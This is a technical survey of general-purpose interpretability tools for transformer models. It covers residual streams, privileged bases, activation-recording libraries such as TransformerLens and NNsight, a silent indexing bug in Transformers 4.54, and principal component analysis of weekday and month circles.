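# General-purpose tools for interpreting the internals of transformer models

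## The parts every transformer shares, and what makes a tool general

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or patches of an image) into a sequence of vectors and revises those vectors through a stack of layers. The design dates from 2017 and underlies most current language models, as well as many systems for images, speech and music. No one specifies a transformer's computation by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the predictions are good, but it doesn't explain how the model makes them. The field of interpretability tries to explain this, and its mechanistic branch studies the numbers inside the model as well as its outputs.

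Some tools in this branch suit one task or one model. Others run on almost any transformer: principal component analysis, Fourier analysis, factoring weight matrices, reading activations as words, and inspecting neurons and attention patterns. But a tool's output may not mean the same thing in a new model as it did in the model where researchers first tried it, and the model may not use a pattern that appears clearly in the output. Both problems come in large part from the architecture.

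### One token's way through the model

This section follows the last token, "in", as a language model continues the text "The Eiffel Tower is in". Every number in the calculation is either a weight or an activation. Training fixes the weights, which are the same for every input. The model computes the activations for each input, and they are lost afterwards unless software records them.

The model begins by looking up "in" in its embedding matrix $W_E$, which holds one vector of $d$ numbers for each entry in the vocabulary. That vector, $h_0$, starts the residual stream, the vector kept for each token position, to which every layer adds its output. A layer consists of an attention block and an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, also called feed-forward). In most current models each block receives a normalised copy $N(h)$ of the stream:

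$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(N(h_{\ell-1})), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(N(h'_\ell)).$$

After all $L$ layers, the final vector $h_L$ is the embedding plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their analysis on this sum in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one layer adds stays there for later layers to read unless some component cancels it by adding its negative.

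Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. An attention head computes three short vectors from each normalised stream vector $x_j$: a query $q_j = W_Q x_j$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. For the token at position $i$ it then computes

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

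The softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The resulting table $A$ is the attention pattern. In the example, a head might give "Tower" a large share of the row for "in", which brings information about the tower to the position where the model must predict. Papers often call the entries of $A$ "attention weights", but they are activations and change with the text. The head's actual weights appear in two products, $W_Q^\top W_K$ (the QK matrix, which sets where the head attends) and $W_O W_V$ (the OV matrix, which sets what it copies). Textbooks usually stack the outputs of all heads and multiply by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals running each head separately and adding the results, so an analyst can study one head at a time.

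The MLP block works on each position alone. Its plain form is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Each entry of $\sigma(W_1x+b_1)$ is a neuron, and a typical block has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Many newer models use a gated form, SwiGLU:

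$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the activation of a gated neuron is the product of two values computed from the same input. This activation can be strongly negative, whereas a ReLU neuron's is always zero or positive. A search for a gated neuron's largest positive activations therefore misses the inputs that make it strongly negative.

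Normalisation keeps the size of the vectors in check. RMSNorm divides by the root-mean-square of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma$:

$$N(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2/d + \varepsilon}} ,$$

with $\varepsilon$ a tiny constant. LayerNorm, the older variant, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates and usually adds a learned offset at the end. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, leave normalisation out of their equations on the ground that an analyst can fold nearly all of it into the neighbouring matrices. What remains for a given input is a single scale factor. That factor is not negligible when one compares layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports measurements in which the length of the stream vector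 grows exponentially with depth, so an addition of fixed size counts for less and less.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final stream vector into one score per vocabulary entry, $z = W_U N(h_L)$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because $h_L$ is a sum, the score for "Paris" splits into contributions from each head and each MLP block, once the scale factor is known. With no layers, and ignoring normalisation, the model would reduce to $W_U W_E$, a table of which token tends to follow which. Full-sized models still contain this direct path, and Elhage and colleagues found that it often helps with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama".

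### Where single coordinates mean something

It makes sense to ask what the 512th number in a vector of 1,280 activations stands for only if the vector space has a natural basis, meaning a set of axes that the architecture singles out. Most papers call this a privileged basis.

Neurons have a privileged basis because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. Two neurons with inputs $(1,-1)$ give $(1,0)$ after ReLU. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$ instead of $(1,0)$. The output therefore depends on the choice of axes.

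The residual stream largely lacks such axes. Every block takes its input from the stream through a matrix and adds its output through another, and these matrices can absorb a rotation. Let $Q$ be any rotation (an orthogonal matrix, so $Q^\top Q = I$). Replace the embedding matrix by $QW_E$, every matrix $W$ that writes to the stream by $QW$, and every matrix $W$ that reads from it by $WQ^\top$. The stream now holds $Qh$ instead of $h$. Rotation preserves length, so RMSNorm without its gains gives $N(Qh) = QN(h)$, and each reading matrix receives

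$$WQ^\top\, Q N(h) = W N(h),$$

exactly what it received before. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking models, states this as a theorem and relies on it. There are two conditions. The gains $\gamma$ must first go into the reading matrices, since, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes, a gain left in place does not commute with $Q$ unless all its entries are equal. And LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean singles out one direction, the vector of all ones, which SliceGPT handles by moving the subtraction into the writing matrices. None of this is peculiar to language: *GLF-Q* (2026) writes out the same replacement rules for vision transformers.

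The rotated model gives the same output as the original on every input, and each neuron has the same activation. Only the coordinates of the residual stream differ, each now a blend of all the old ones. A quick way to check any tool is to run it on both models and compare the results. Principal component analysis finds the same variances in both, along rotated directions. A ranking of residual coordinates by size differs between the two, so it describes how the model stores its numbers.

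Trained models depart from this theory. Tim Dettmers had observed that in large transformers a few stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates out of 1,280. As a general test, they used kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. If features lie in random directions, the coordinates of one activation vector should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but randomly rotating the same activations reduced it to almost exactly 3.

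They then tested possible causes one at a time. A version of RMSNorm with no preferred axes left the outliers in place. Rotating the weights of the trained model barely changed its loss, which was evidence against rounding errors as the cause. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream, so that the layers computed in one set of axes and the stream used another. This model trained as well as the original, but the heavy tails vanished from the stream and reappeared in the axes where the layers computed.

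This left Adam, the usual training algorithm, as the remaining possible cause. Adam scales the step for each weight separately, so it depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. The 2023 experiments did not prove that Adam was responsible, but later work supports it. A small replication with 12 million parameters, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, found no privileged basis after training with plain gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) almost eliminated the outliers with a variant of Adam that scales in rotated axes. *S2D* (2026) reviews further evidence of this kind and treats the extreme magnitudes as preventable artefacts.

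A model may depend on outlier coordinates that are artefacts of its training, even though a differently trained model would do without them. *BERT Busters* (2021) disabled a handful of these coordinates, affecting less than 0.0001% of the parameters, and badly disrupted all six BERT-family models it tested. The damage varied in four other transformers. The sensible default is to distrust single residual coordinates but check for the few exceptions.

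Neurons can be hard to interpret even when they form a privileged basis. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* distinguishes a privileged basis, which we can predict from the architecture, from an interpretable basis, whose directions correspond to things a person can name. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things, such as pictures of dice and poets. One proposed reason is superposition, the disputed hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap.

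### What differs from model to model

The equations above describe a standard case, and current models vary nearly every part of it.

| Part | Variants | Consequence for analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of attention | In a decoder, each position draws only on itself and earlier ones; in an encoder such as BERT, on both sides | An encoder does not predict a next token at each position |
| Position encoding | A vector added to the embedding, or a rotation of queries and keys (rotary encoding) | With rotary encoding, a head's QK score depends on distance as well as content |
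| Normalisation | LayerNorm or RMSNorm | LayerNorm needs extra algebra before a rotation of the stream |
| Keys and values | One set per head, or one set for several heads | Heads that share a set are not separate units in the weights |
| MLP | Plain, gated, or mixture of experts, where a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks | A neuron in an expert has no activation on tokens that go elsewhere |
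| Attention rule | Softmax, or linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size | Linear attention produces no ready-made table to plot |

Shared keys and values are common: Barez and colleagues list grouped-query attention in Llama 3 and a compressed relative of it in DeepSeek-V3.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two open mixture-of-experts models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, shows how far the changes can go. The models' attention layers merge the keys and values of a run of tokens into one entry, so a cell of the attention pattern may refer to a block of text. An added term in the softmax lets a head's total attention fall close to zero, so the rows of the pattern no longer have to sum to one. In the earliest layers, a fixed hash of the token's identity determines which experts are used, so an analyst who finds experts specialising in particular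 words there is seeing the effect of the hash function.

DeepSeek-V4 also changes the training algorithm, using Muon instead of Adam for most of the weights. Muon adjusts each weight matrix as a whole and does not favour particular axes. Adam still trains the embeddings, the output matrix and the normalisation gains. If the optimiser explanation of outliers is right, outliers should be weaker in such a model, which the kurtosis test could check.

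The deepest change concerns the residual stream itself. Where a standard model keeps one vector per position, DeepSeek-V4 keeps $n$ parallel ones, stacked as the rows of a matrix $X_\ell$, and updates them by

$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell\, \mathcal F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell).$$

The row vector $A_\ell$ (unrelated to the attention pattern) combines the streams into one input for the block $\mathcal F_\ell$. $C_\ell$ distributes the block's output over the streams, and $B_\ell$ mixes the streams with each other. In a standard model the corresponding factors are all 1. Here the model computes them partly from the input, so some of the coefficients connecting the layers are activations.

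*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures what the smaller model does with its four streams. A typical block effectively uses about two of them, and which stream dominates changes with depth. Switching off the mixing by replacing $B_\ell$ with the identity matrix raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, by 41% in layers 0 to 21 but only 1.9% in layers 22 to 42. Replacing each early mixer with its own average over a sample of text raised perplexity by only 0.2%, so the early mixing is necessary but hardly needs to vary from token to token.

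### Three senses of "general"

A tool can be general across tasks, across transformers, or across all neural networks, and being general in one of these ways doesn't guarantee the others. Researchers can inspect attention patterns in nearly every transformer, whatever its task, but not in networks without attention. Principal component analysis works on any architecture because it needs only a set of vectors. Barez and colleagues trace its use on network internals back to Elman, who in 1991 followed the hidden states of a simple recurrent network from word to word, long before transformers existed. Fourier analysis also works on any architecture, but it suits fewer tasks because it needs inputs with an order, such as numbers or days of the week, over which something can oscillate. Reading activations as words requires an output vocabulary, which an image classifier lacks.

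What an analyst must supply varies as much.

| What the tool needs | Tools | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | Singular value decomposition; QK and OV matrices | Any weight matrix; QK and OV need attention heads |
| Unlabelled activations | Principal component analysis; sparse autoencoders; lenses; inspection of neurons and attention patterns | Any network for the first two; the others need the part in question |
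| A structured set of inputs | Fourier analysis of activations | Any network, few tasks |
| Labels | Linear probes | Any network, one property at a time |
| A measure of behaviour | Ablation; activation patching | Any network whose internal values one can change |

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a labelled property, such as whether a word is a noun, from activations. Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with an average, to see what changes. Zhao's mixers show how much the result can depend on which of the two is used. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes with it, so it also needs paired inputs. Some tools fit more than one row. For example, Fourier analysis of an embedding matrix needs only the weights, provided the vocabulary contains an ordered set such as the numbers.

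Methods lower in the table require more and support stronger conclusions. Weights and unlabelled activations can show that a structure exists. A probe can show that a property is recoverable from the activations, but leaves open whether the model uses it. Only interventions can test that, and they require a behaviour that can be scored. Such a behaviour can be hard to find. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) wanted to patch activations in a 781-million-parameter model while it completed factual statements, but found that it completed 65 of 21,919 prompts correctly. They instead measured the shift in the whole distribution over next tokens.

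### The case for transformer-specific methods

In March 2024, Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues argued in *Transformer-specific Interpretability*, a tutorial at the European computational linguistics conference EACL, that generality was the wrong aim and that researchers should move from model-agnostic methods to methods built on the transformer's own mathematics. They classed as model-agnostic probing, behavioural studies and feature attribution, which scores each input token by its influence on the output. Researchers had carried these methods over from earlier architectures, but the methods disagreed with one another and their findings were unstable across domains. Methods designed around layers, heads and the division of labour between attention and MLP let researchers ask more exact questions. The tutorial's examples include measures of how much each token's vector draws on every other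 token, the search for subnetworks responsible for a task, and the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to intermediate layers.

The complaint about disagreement is fair, but it applies mainly to methods that rank input tokens. Principal component analysis, Fourier analysis and matrix factoring are not in the tutorial's outline, and they are not used to claim that a particular word caused an output. The line between general and architecture-specific methods is also less sharp than those labels suggest. The logit lens and the search for subnetworks are architecture-specific, but they apply across tasks and to most transformers. Ablation, which much of the subnetwork work relies on, can also be used on models that aren't transformers.

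Newer models that don't fit the standard equations provide a stronger argument for keeping general tools. Peng and colleagues observe that most interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream and do not carry over directly to models with several. For their own four-stream model, they used a similarity measure between sets of activations, activation patching, and ablation, which rely on fewer assumptions. The similarity measure alone would have misled them, because streams 1 and 3 scored as fairly similar. When they set both streams to zero and then restored one, restoring stream 3 repaired on average 82% of the damage to the model's predictions, while restoring stream 1 repaired 67%.

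## Recording activations across model families

Peng and colleagues needed software with access to the running model to set a stream to zero and restore it. Most interpretability tools need the same access, because they have to copy activations before the model discards them. They usually get it through a hook, a function that an analyst attaches to one part of a model and that runs whenever that part runs.

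### What a hook does

Most open models run in PyTorch, a programming framework that arranges a network as a tree of modules, from whole layers down to single weight matrices. During a forward pass, one run from input tokens to output scores, every module receives an array of numbers and returns another. A forward hook is a function that runs just after a module and receives its output, while a pre-hook runs just before and receives the input. Copying the array doesn't affect the model's computation, but if a hook changes the array, all later steps use the changed numbers.

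In an example from *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) run Llama-3.1-8B on the prompt "The truth is the" with a pre-hook attached to $W_{\text{down}}$, the last matrix of the MLP block, in layer 16. The input to that matrix is the vector of neuron activations, and the hook sets three of them to 10 at the last token. This inverts the meaning of the model's output, for example from "truth" to "lie". Llama's MLP is gated, and the multiplication that produces a neuron's activation is not a module, so it has no output to hook. The analyst has to hook the input to the next matrix instead. The hook stays attached and alters every later run until someone removes it.

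### How much there is to store

A recorded activation usually has three axes: prompts, tokens and width. The quick-start example for NDIF's *nnsight* records one layer of GPT-2 on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and gets an array of 1 × 10 × 768 numbers, for one prompt of ten tokens and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. The storage for one layer is

$$\text{bytes} = \text{tokens} \times \text{width} \times \text{bytes per number},$$

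which here, at four bytes per number, comes to 30,720 bytes.

Real studies use far more text and wider models. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists a configuration, HYV3, with 80 layers and a width of 4,096. At two bytes per number, the output of one such layer for a million tokens takes

$$10^6 \times 4096 \times 2 \approx 8.2 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes},$$

or 8.2 gigabytes, and all 80 layers take 655. Other activations cost more.

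| What one layer yields | Numbers per token | A million tokens, two bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 4,096 | 8.2 GB |
| Neurons, for an MLP 13,312 wide | 13,312 | 26.6 GB |
| One head's attention pattern, for prompts of 8,192 tokens | 8,192 | 16.4 GB |

The size in the last row grows with the length of the prompt, because every token has an entry for every other token. A layer with 64 heads would need about a terabyte. Analysts therefore choose what to keep. A study of only the last position needs 82 megabytes per layer for 10,000 prompts.

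### Rewriting the model or wrapping it

To attach a hook, the analyst must know the module's name, and names differ between models. Most researchers load open models through Hugging Face's Transformers library. It keeps GPT-2's layers under `model.transformer.h` and Llama's under `model.model.layers`, so code written for one fails on the other (Dumas, 2025, *nnterp*).

TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, originally dealt with this by rewriting the models. Its developers wrote one general transformer and mapped each new architecture into it, so an analyst could request `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, the residual stream before the first layer, in any supported model. Each architecture required manual work, and a rewritten model can differ slightly from the original. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls any such divergence "a latent source of bugs".

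NNsight, from a team at Northeastern University, leaves the Hugging Face code unchanged and exposes each module's inputs and outputs. The analyst writes ordinary Python inside a marked block, and NNsight runs it interleaved with the forward pass. The 2024 design first turned this code into an intervention graph, a record of which values the experiment takes from the model, what it does with them and where it puts the results. In version 0.6.2, according to the documentation for NDIF's *nnsight*, the analyst's code runs in its own thread and waits until the model reaches the requested module. A request for layer 5 followed by one for layer 2 therefore fails, because layer 2 has already run. NNsight works with any PyTorch network and preserves the original's exact behaviour, but it also inherits the inconsistent module names.

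Pyvene, another library for PyTorch, attaches hooks automatically based on a configuration that lists which activations to collect or overwrite. It can also run on top of NNsight. An analyst who only wants to read activations may not need a separate library, since many models in the Transformers library can return their layer outputs and attention patterns on request.

Speed is not much of a reason to choose one library over another when the model runs on the analyst's own machine. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed four libraries on three models and found that TransformerLens took about three times as long as the others to load the weights, probably because it converted them to its own format. Activation patching took nearly the same time in all four libraries on Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, though TransformerLens was almost three times slower on GPT2-XL.

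When converting a model, the older TransformerLens loader by default folded the normalisation gains into the next weight matrices, removed the mean from what each block adds to the residual stream, and centred the unembedding. These changes preserve the model's predictions but alter some of its activations, so a direction found in the converted model may not match the corresponding direction in the original.

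### Where the libraries stand in 2026

Since version 3.0, which Larson announced on 17 April 2026, TransformerLens has placed an adapter around the Hugging Face model instead of rewriting it. The adapter records which modules in that architecture are the embedding, the attention blocks, and so on, and attaches hooks under uniform names. Version 2.0 covered roughly two dozen model families, while 3.0 began with 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. These include two Mamba architectures, which are not transformers, though Larson describes their support as a rough proof of concept. A test suite compares each adapter's outputs with those of the Hugging Face model. The old loader still works, but the next major version will drop it, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*.

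The new loader also keeps the raw weights. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, users must now call `enable_compatibility_mode()` to get the old processing. An old notebook moved to the new loader without that call can therefore produce different numbers under the same hook name.

NNsight still wraps the original model and, as of version 0.8.4, supports image-generating diffusion models and vLLM, a fast engine for serving language models. Only versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens therefore differ from NNsight by rewriting models rather than wrapping them. Both libraries now depend on Hugging Face's code, so a change in that code can affect either.

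### Common names and four checks

Dumas wrote nnterp in 2025 to give NNsight the uniform names it lacked. For each architecture, the library maps the original names to common ones. GPT-2's `h` becomes `layers`, `attn` becomes `self_attn`, and `ln_f`, the final normalisation, becomes `ln_final`. The original names still work, but an analyst can also write `layers_output[5]` for GPT-2, Llama or Gemma and always get the array of residual stream vectors.

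On loading a model, nnterp runs four checks:

- The outputs of the modules have the expected shapes.
- Attention probabilities sum to 1.
- Interventions change the model's output.
- Skipping a layer preserves causality, meaning that a change can affect only what the model computes afterwards.

These tests catch gross errors, but Dumas presents them as sanity checks, not guarantees. They could miss a dictionary that swapped the attention block with the MLP block. The shapes would still be right, because both blocks add vectors of the same width to the residual stream, and interventions would still change the output. The test that each row of an attention pattern sums to 1 can also reject a correct recording, because the rows need not sum to 1 in DeepSeek-V4.

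Dumas gives the library's coverage as 16 architecture families in the abstract and 21 in the body. The appendix lists 26 model classes that passed testing, but some are variants of one family (BLOOM and Gemma 3 each appear twice), so the total depends on what counts as a family. Attention probabilities were not yet available for four of the 26, including GPT-OSS and DBRX. The paper leaves encoder-decoder models, the router scores of mixture-of-experts models and neuron activations to future work, so anyone studying neurons would still have to use the model's own module names.

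### The bug after version 4.54

Transformers 4.54 came out on 25 July 2025. According to the *release notes* (2025), the code for standard Llama models is down to 500 lines, part of an effort to make the library smaller and faster. Dumas reports that from this version on, Llama and Qwen layers return their activations as a plain array instead of a tuple (a short list with the array as its first item).

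Analysts had been writing `output[0]` to take the array out of the tuple. Applied to a plain array, the same expression selects the first prompt in the batch. If an experiment sets `output[0][:]` to zero for a batch of 32 prompts, the old version erases the layer's output for all 32, but the new one erases it only for the first, and the average effect over the batch shrinks to about 1/32 of its true size. The program reports no error, so the analyst may conclude that the layer hardly matters.

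Reading activations goes wrong in the same way. `output[0][:, -1]` used to return the last token's vector for every prompt, but now returns the last coordinate of every token's vector in the first prompt. Code that explicitly indexed all three axes was safer because it crashed instead of returning the wrong values.

Dumas writes that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments but doesn't list them, so the damage to published results is unknown. The checks in nnterp caught the change on the day of the release.

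According to the documentation for NNsight 0.6.2, GPT-2's layers return tuples. According to the page for 0.8.4, a GPT-2 block returns a plain array, while attention modules still return a tuple. In version 5 of Transformers, the image-text model CLIP began returning an empty value instead of attention patterns, and *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned* corrected the error. Transformers' own method of collecting activations temporarily replaced functions inside the model. In *Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation*, Cyrilvallez (2026) found that two threads running the model at once could interfere with each other's replacements.

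Two simple tests would expose many such errors. For a hook that changes activations, the analyst can run two different prompts in one batch and check that both outputs change. For a hook that reads the last layer, applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to the recorded vectors should reproduce the model's scores. Recording the library version with the results also lets others trace a discrepancy.

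### Why attention patterns are harder to get

A layer's output exists as an array because the next layer needs it. An attention pattern need not exist as a complete table at any point. With $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ for the score between positions $i$ and $j$, a head's output before $W_O$ is

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}.$$

A program can build up both sums a few positions at a time and discard each batch of scores after adding it in. FlashAttention-2 does this by splitting the calculation into small blocks and using fast on-chip memory, as Hugging Face explains. It avoids writing out the full table of scores, whose size grows with the square of the prompt length, so a hook has no table to copy.

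To record the attention pattern, the analyst must switch to the slower "eager" code, which Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* describes as a simple matrix multiplication. Even then, the pattern may be only an intermediate variable within a function, where an ordinary module hook can't reach it. NNsight can rewrite the function to make each operation inside it accessible, and nnterp uses this to provide attention probabilities. Dumas warns that renaming one variable in a new release may break this method. The analyst can instead record the queries and keys, after any position encoding, and recompute the pattern for a few heads. Storage then grows only in proportion to the number of tokens.

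### Running experiments on someone else's machine

Many researchers cannot run large models at all. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite a 530-billion-parameter model that needs a terabyte of GPU memory. They surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Much better open models were available at the time.

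The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service from the same team, keeps large open models loaded on a shared cluster. An analyst adds `remote=True` to an NNsight experiment, which then runs on the cluster and returns only the values marked for saving. Several users can share one copy of a model because each experiment's changes affect only its own run, not the stored weights. In the team's tests, using NDIF added a roughly constant delay but saved time for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

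Sending back large recordings is still slow. One of the team's tests used a network that carried about 60 megabytes per second. At that rate, the 8.2 gigabytes from one layer in the earlier calculation would take more than two minutes, and all 80 layers about three hours. It is better to compute the final measurement on the server and download only that. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a European pilot of the same system. Sixteen researchers used it in May and June 2025, with models of up to 70 billion parameters running on eight GPUs. The service was mostly stable, but activation downloads were also slow and some models occasionally froze.

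Researchers with their own clusters can use faster software if they accept a narrower choice of activations. *vLLM-Lens*, a 2026 add-on for vLLM, records and changes only the residual stream, but works on models of up to a trillion parameters. In its developers' tests, it extracted one layer's activations from a 30-billion-parameter model 8 times faster than plain Transformers and 45 times faster than TransformerLens. The developers had tuned it on the cluster they used for these tests, and a forthcoming version of NNsight matched its speed on a single GPU.

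None of these services gives access to the internals of a closed model. The developers of GPT-4 and Claude do not release the weights, and Heithoff and colleagues note that their public interfaces restrict access to activations and gradients. Outsiders can study such a model's output, but cannot factor its matrices, record its residual stream or ablate its heads. The developers can do all of this, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe an internal Anthropic system, Garçon, that lets its researchers inspect large models remotely. They argue that companies could offer outsiders a service like NDIF without revealing the weights. Until a company does, outsiders can repeat the developers' experiments only on open models, which may give different results.

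## Principal component analysis of activations

Activations recorded from one layer form a table with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate, often thousands of columns. A single column seldom means much in the residual stream, because the architecture gives the stream no natural axes. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes its axes from the data instead. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, define the first principal component as the direction along which the data vary most, and the second as the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variance. Later components continue in the same way.

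PCA needs no labels or training, so it is a natural first analysis to run on a new model. But it ranks directions by variance, which measures how much the activations differ across inputs, and the model may rely little on the directions that vary most.

### The procedure

Suppose an analyst wants to know how a model represents the days of the week.

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a set of inputs. The analyst might take the residual stream after layer 8 at the weekday's own token, for 700 sentences that each mention one day. In a model 4,096 wide, this gives a matrix $X$ with 700 rows and 4,096 columns.
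2. Centre the data: subtract the average row $\bar x$ from every row to get $X_c$.
3. Compute the covariance matrix and factor it,
$$C = \frac{1}{n-1}X_c^\top X_c = V\Lambda V^\top .$$
The columns $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of $V$ are the principal components, and the diagonal entries $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ of $\Lambda$ are the variances along them.
4. Read the explained variance of each component, $\lambda_k / \sum_j \lambda_j$.
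5. Give each input a score on each component, $(x_i-\bar x)\cdot v_k$. Sort the inputs by score and read the ones at both ends, then plot one component's scores against another's.

Without step 2, the decomposition captures the average vector as well as the variation around it. If the average is long, as it often is in the residual stream, the first component points in almost the same direction and describes what all the inputs have in common. Step 5 is the most prone to wishful interpretation, since ten sentences from one end of a component nearly always suggest some theme. It helps to read sentences from the middle too. The choice of which end is positive is arbitrary.

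PCA on $n$ vectors gives at most $n-1$ components, so the averages for seven weekdays give at most six.

There are several ways to summarise step 4. Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, use the share of the top two components, the number of components needed to reach 90% of the variance, and the effective rank,

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j},$$

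which is 1 when a single direction holds all the variance and $d$ when all $d$ directions hold equal shares. They treat variance concentrated in a few components as a sign of interpretable structure. It can equally be a sign that something large and dull is in the way.

### A circle in 2% of the variance

A toy model has three uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100, 1 and 1. The first might track sentence length. The other two place the days of the week on a circle, with day $k$ at $\sqrt2\,(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}, \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7})$.

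The total variance is 102. The first component is the first coordinate, with 100/102 or 98% of the variance, and the other two have just under 1% each. The effective rank is 1.12. Keeping only the first component discards the information about the days, and plotting the first two shows the circle projected onto a single axis. The circle appears in the plot of components 2 and 3, which an analyst may never make because the first component already explains 98% of the variance.

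Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives all three a variance of 1. The first coordinate no longer hides the circle, but PCA still cannot single out the circle, because every direction now has the same variance. Sampling noise decides which axes PCA returns, and they may well mix sentence length with the days. In the residual stream, standardising also makes the result depend on the arbitrary axes in which the model stores its activations, which plain PCA avoids.

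Averaging works better here. If sentence length is unrelated to the day, the means over 1,000 sentences per day have a variance of only about 0.1 along the first coordinate, while the circle keeps its full size. In PCA on the seven means, the circle then accounts for about 95% of the variance. However, the analyst has to supply the day labels and can no longer see how the individual sentences scatter.

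### What the choice of layer, position and inputs does

Changing only the layer can greatly change how much of the variance the first two components explain. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, ran Gemma 3 4B on 85 statements, some coherent and others contradictory or paradoxical, and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. The share of the variance that the first two components explained rose from 59.5% at the embedding to 94.3% at layer 12. By layer 18 it had fallen to 74.4%, and by layer 33 to 52.4%.

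The choice of token position matters as much. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. At the token for the starting month, they found the months arranged in a circle at every depth. At the last token, where the model produces its answer, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

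The choice of inputs determines what can vary in the activations. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock hours and seven days. As in the toy example, the first component followed the hour, and the weekday circle lay in components 2 and 3. If all the sentences had used the same hour, there would have been no variance between hours for the first component to capture.

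### Circles for days and months

The best-known finding of this kind comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which looked for concepts that a model needs at least two directions to represent, although many researchers had assumed that one was enough. Engels and colleagues took directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned from GPT-2's activations, grouped similar ones into 1,000 clusters, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and ran PCA on each reconstruction. Three clusters, one each for days, months and years of the twentieth century, had their items in order around a circle. The circle was usually in the second and third components. The first component was an "intensity" that set the circle's radius, so the whole shape was closer to a cone. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

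They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekday questions right | Month questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, so a clear structure in PCA doesn't imply that the model has the corresponding ability. For the other two models, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the first five components at the weekday's token to positions on a circle. They moved the activation to another day's position and replaced everything outside the circle with its average over the prompts. In early layers this shifted the answer almost as much as copying in the whole layer from a prompt about the other day. The circle therefore gives the later layers enough information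 about which day the question mentions.

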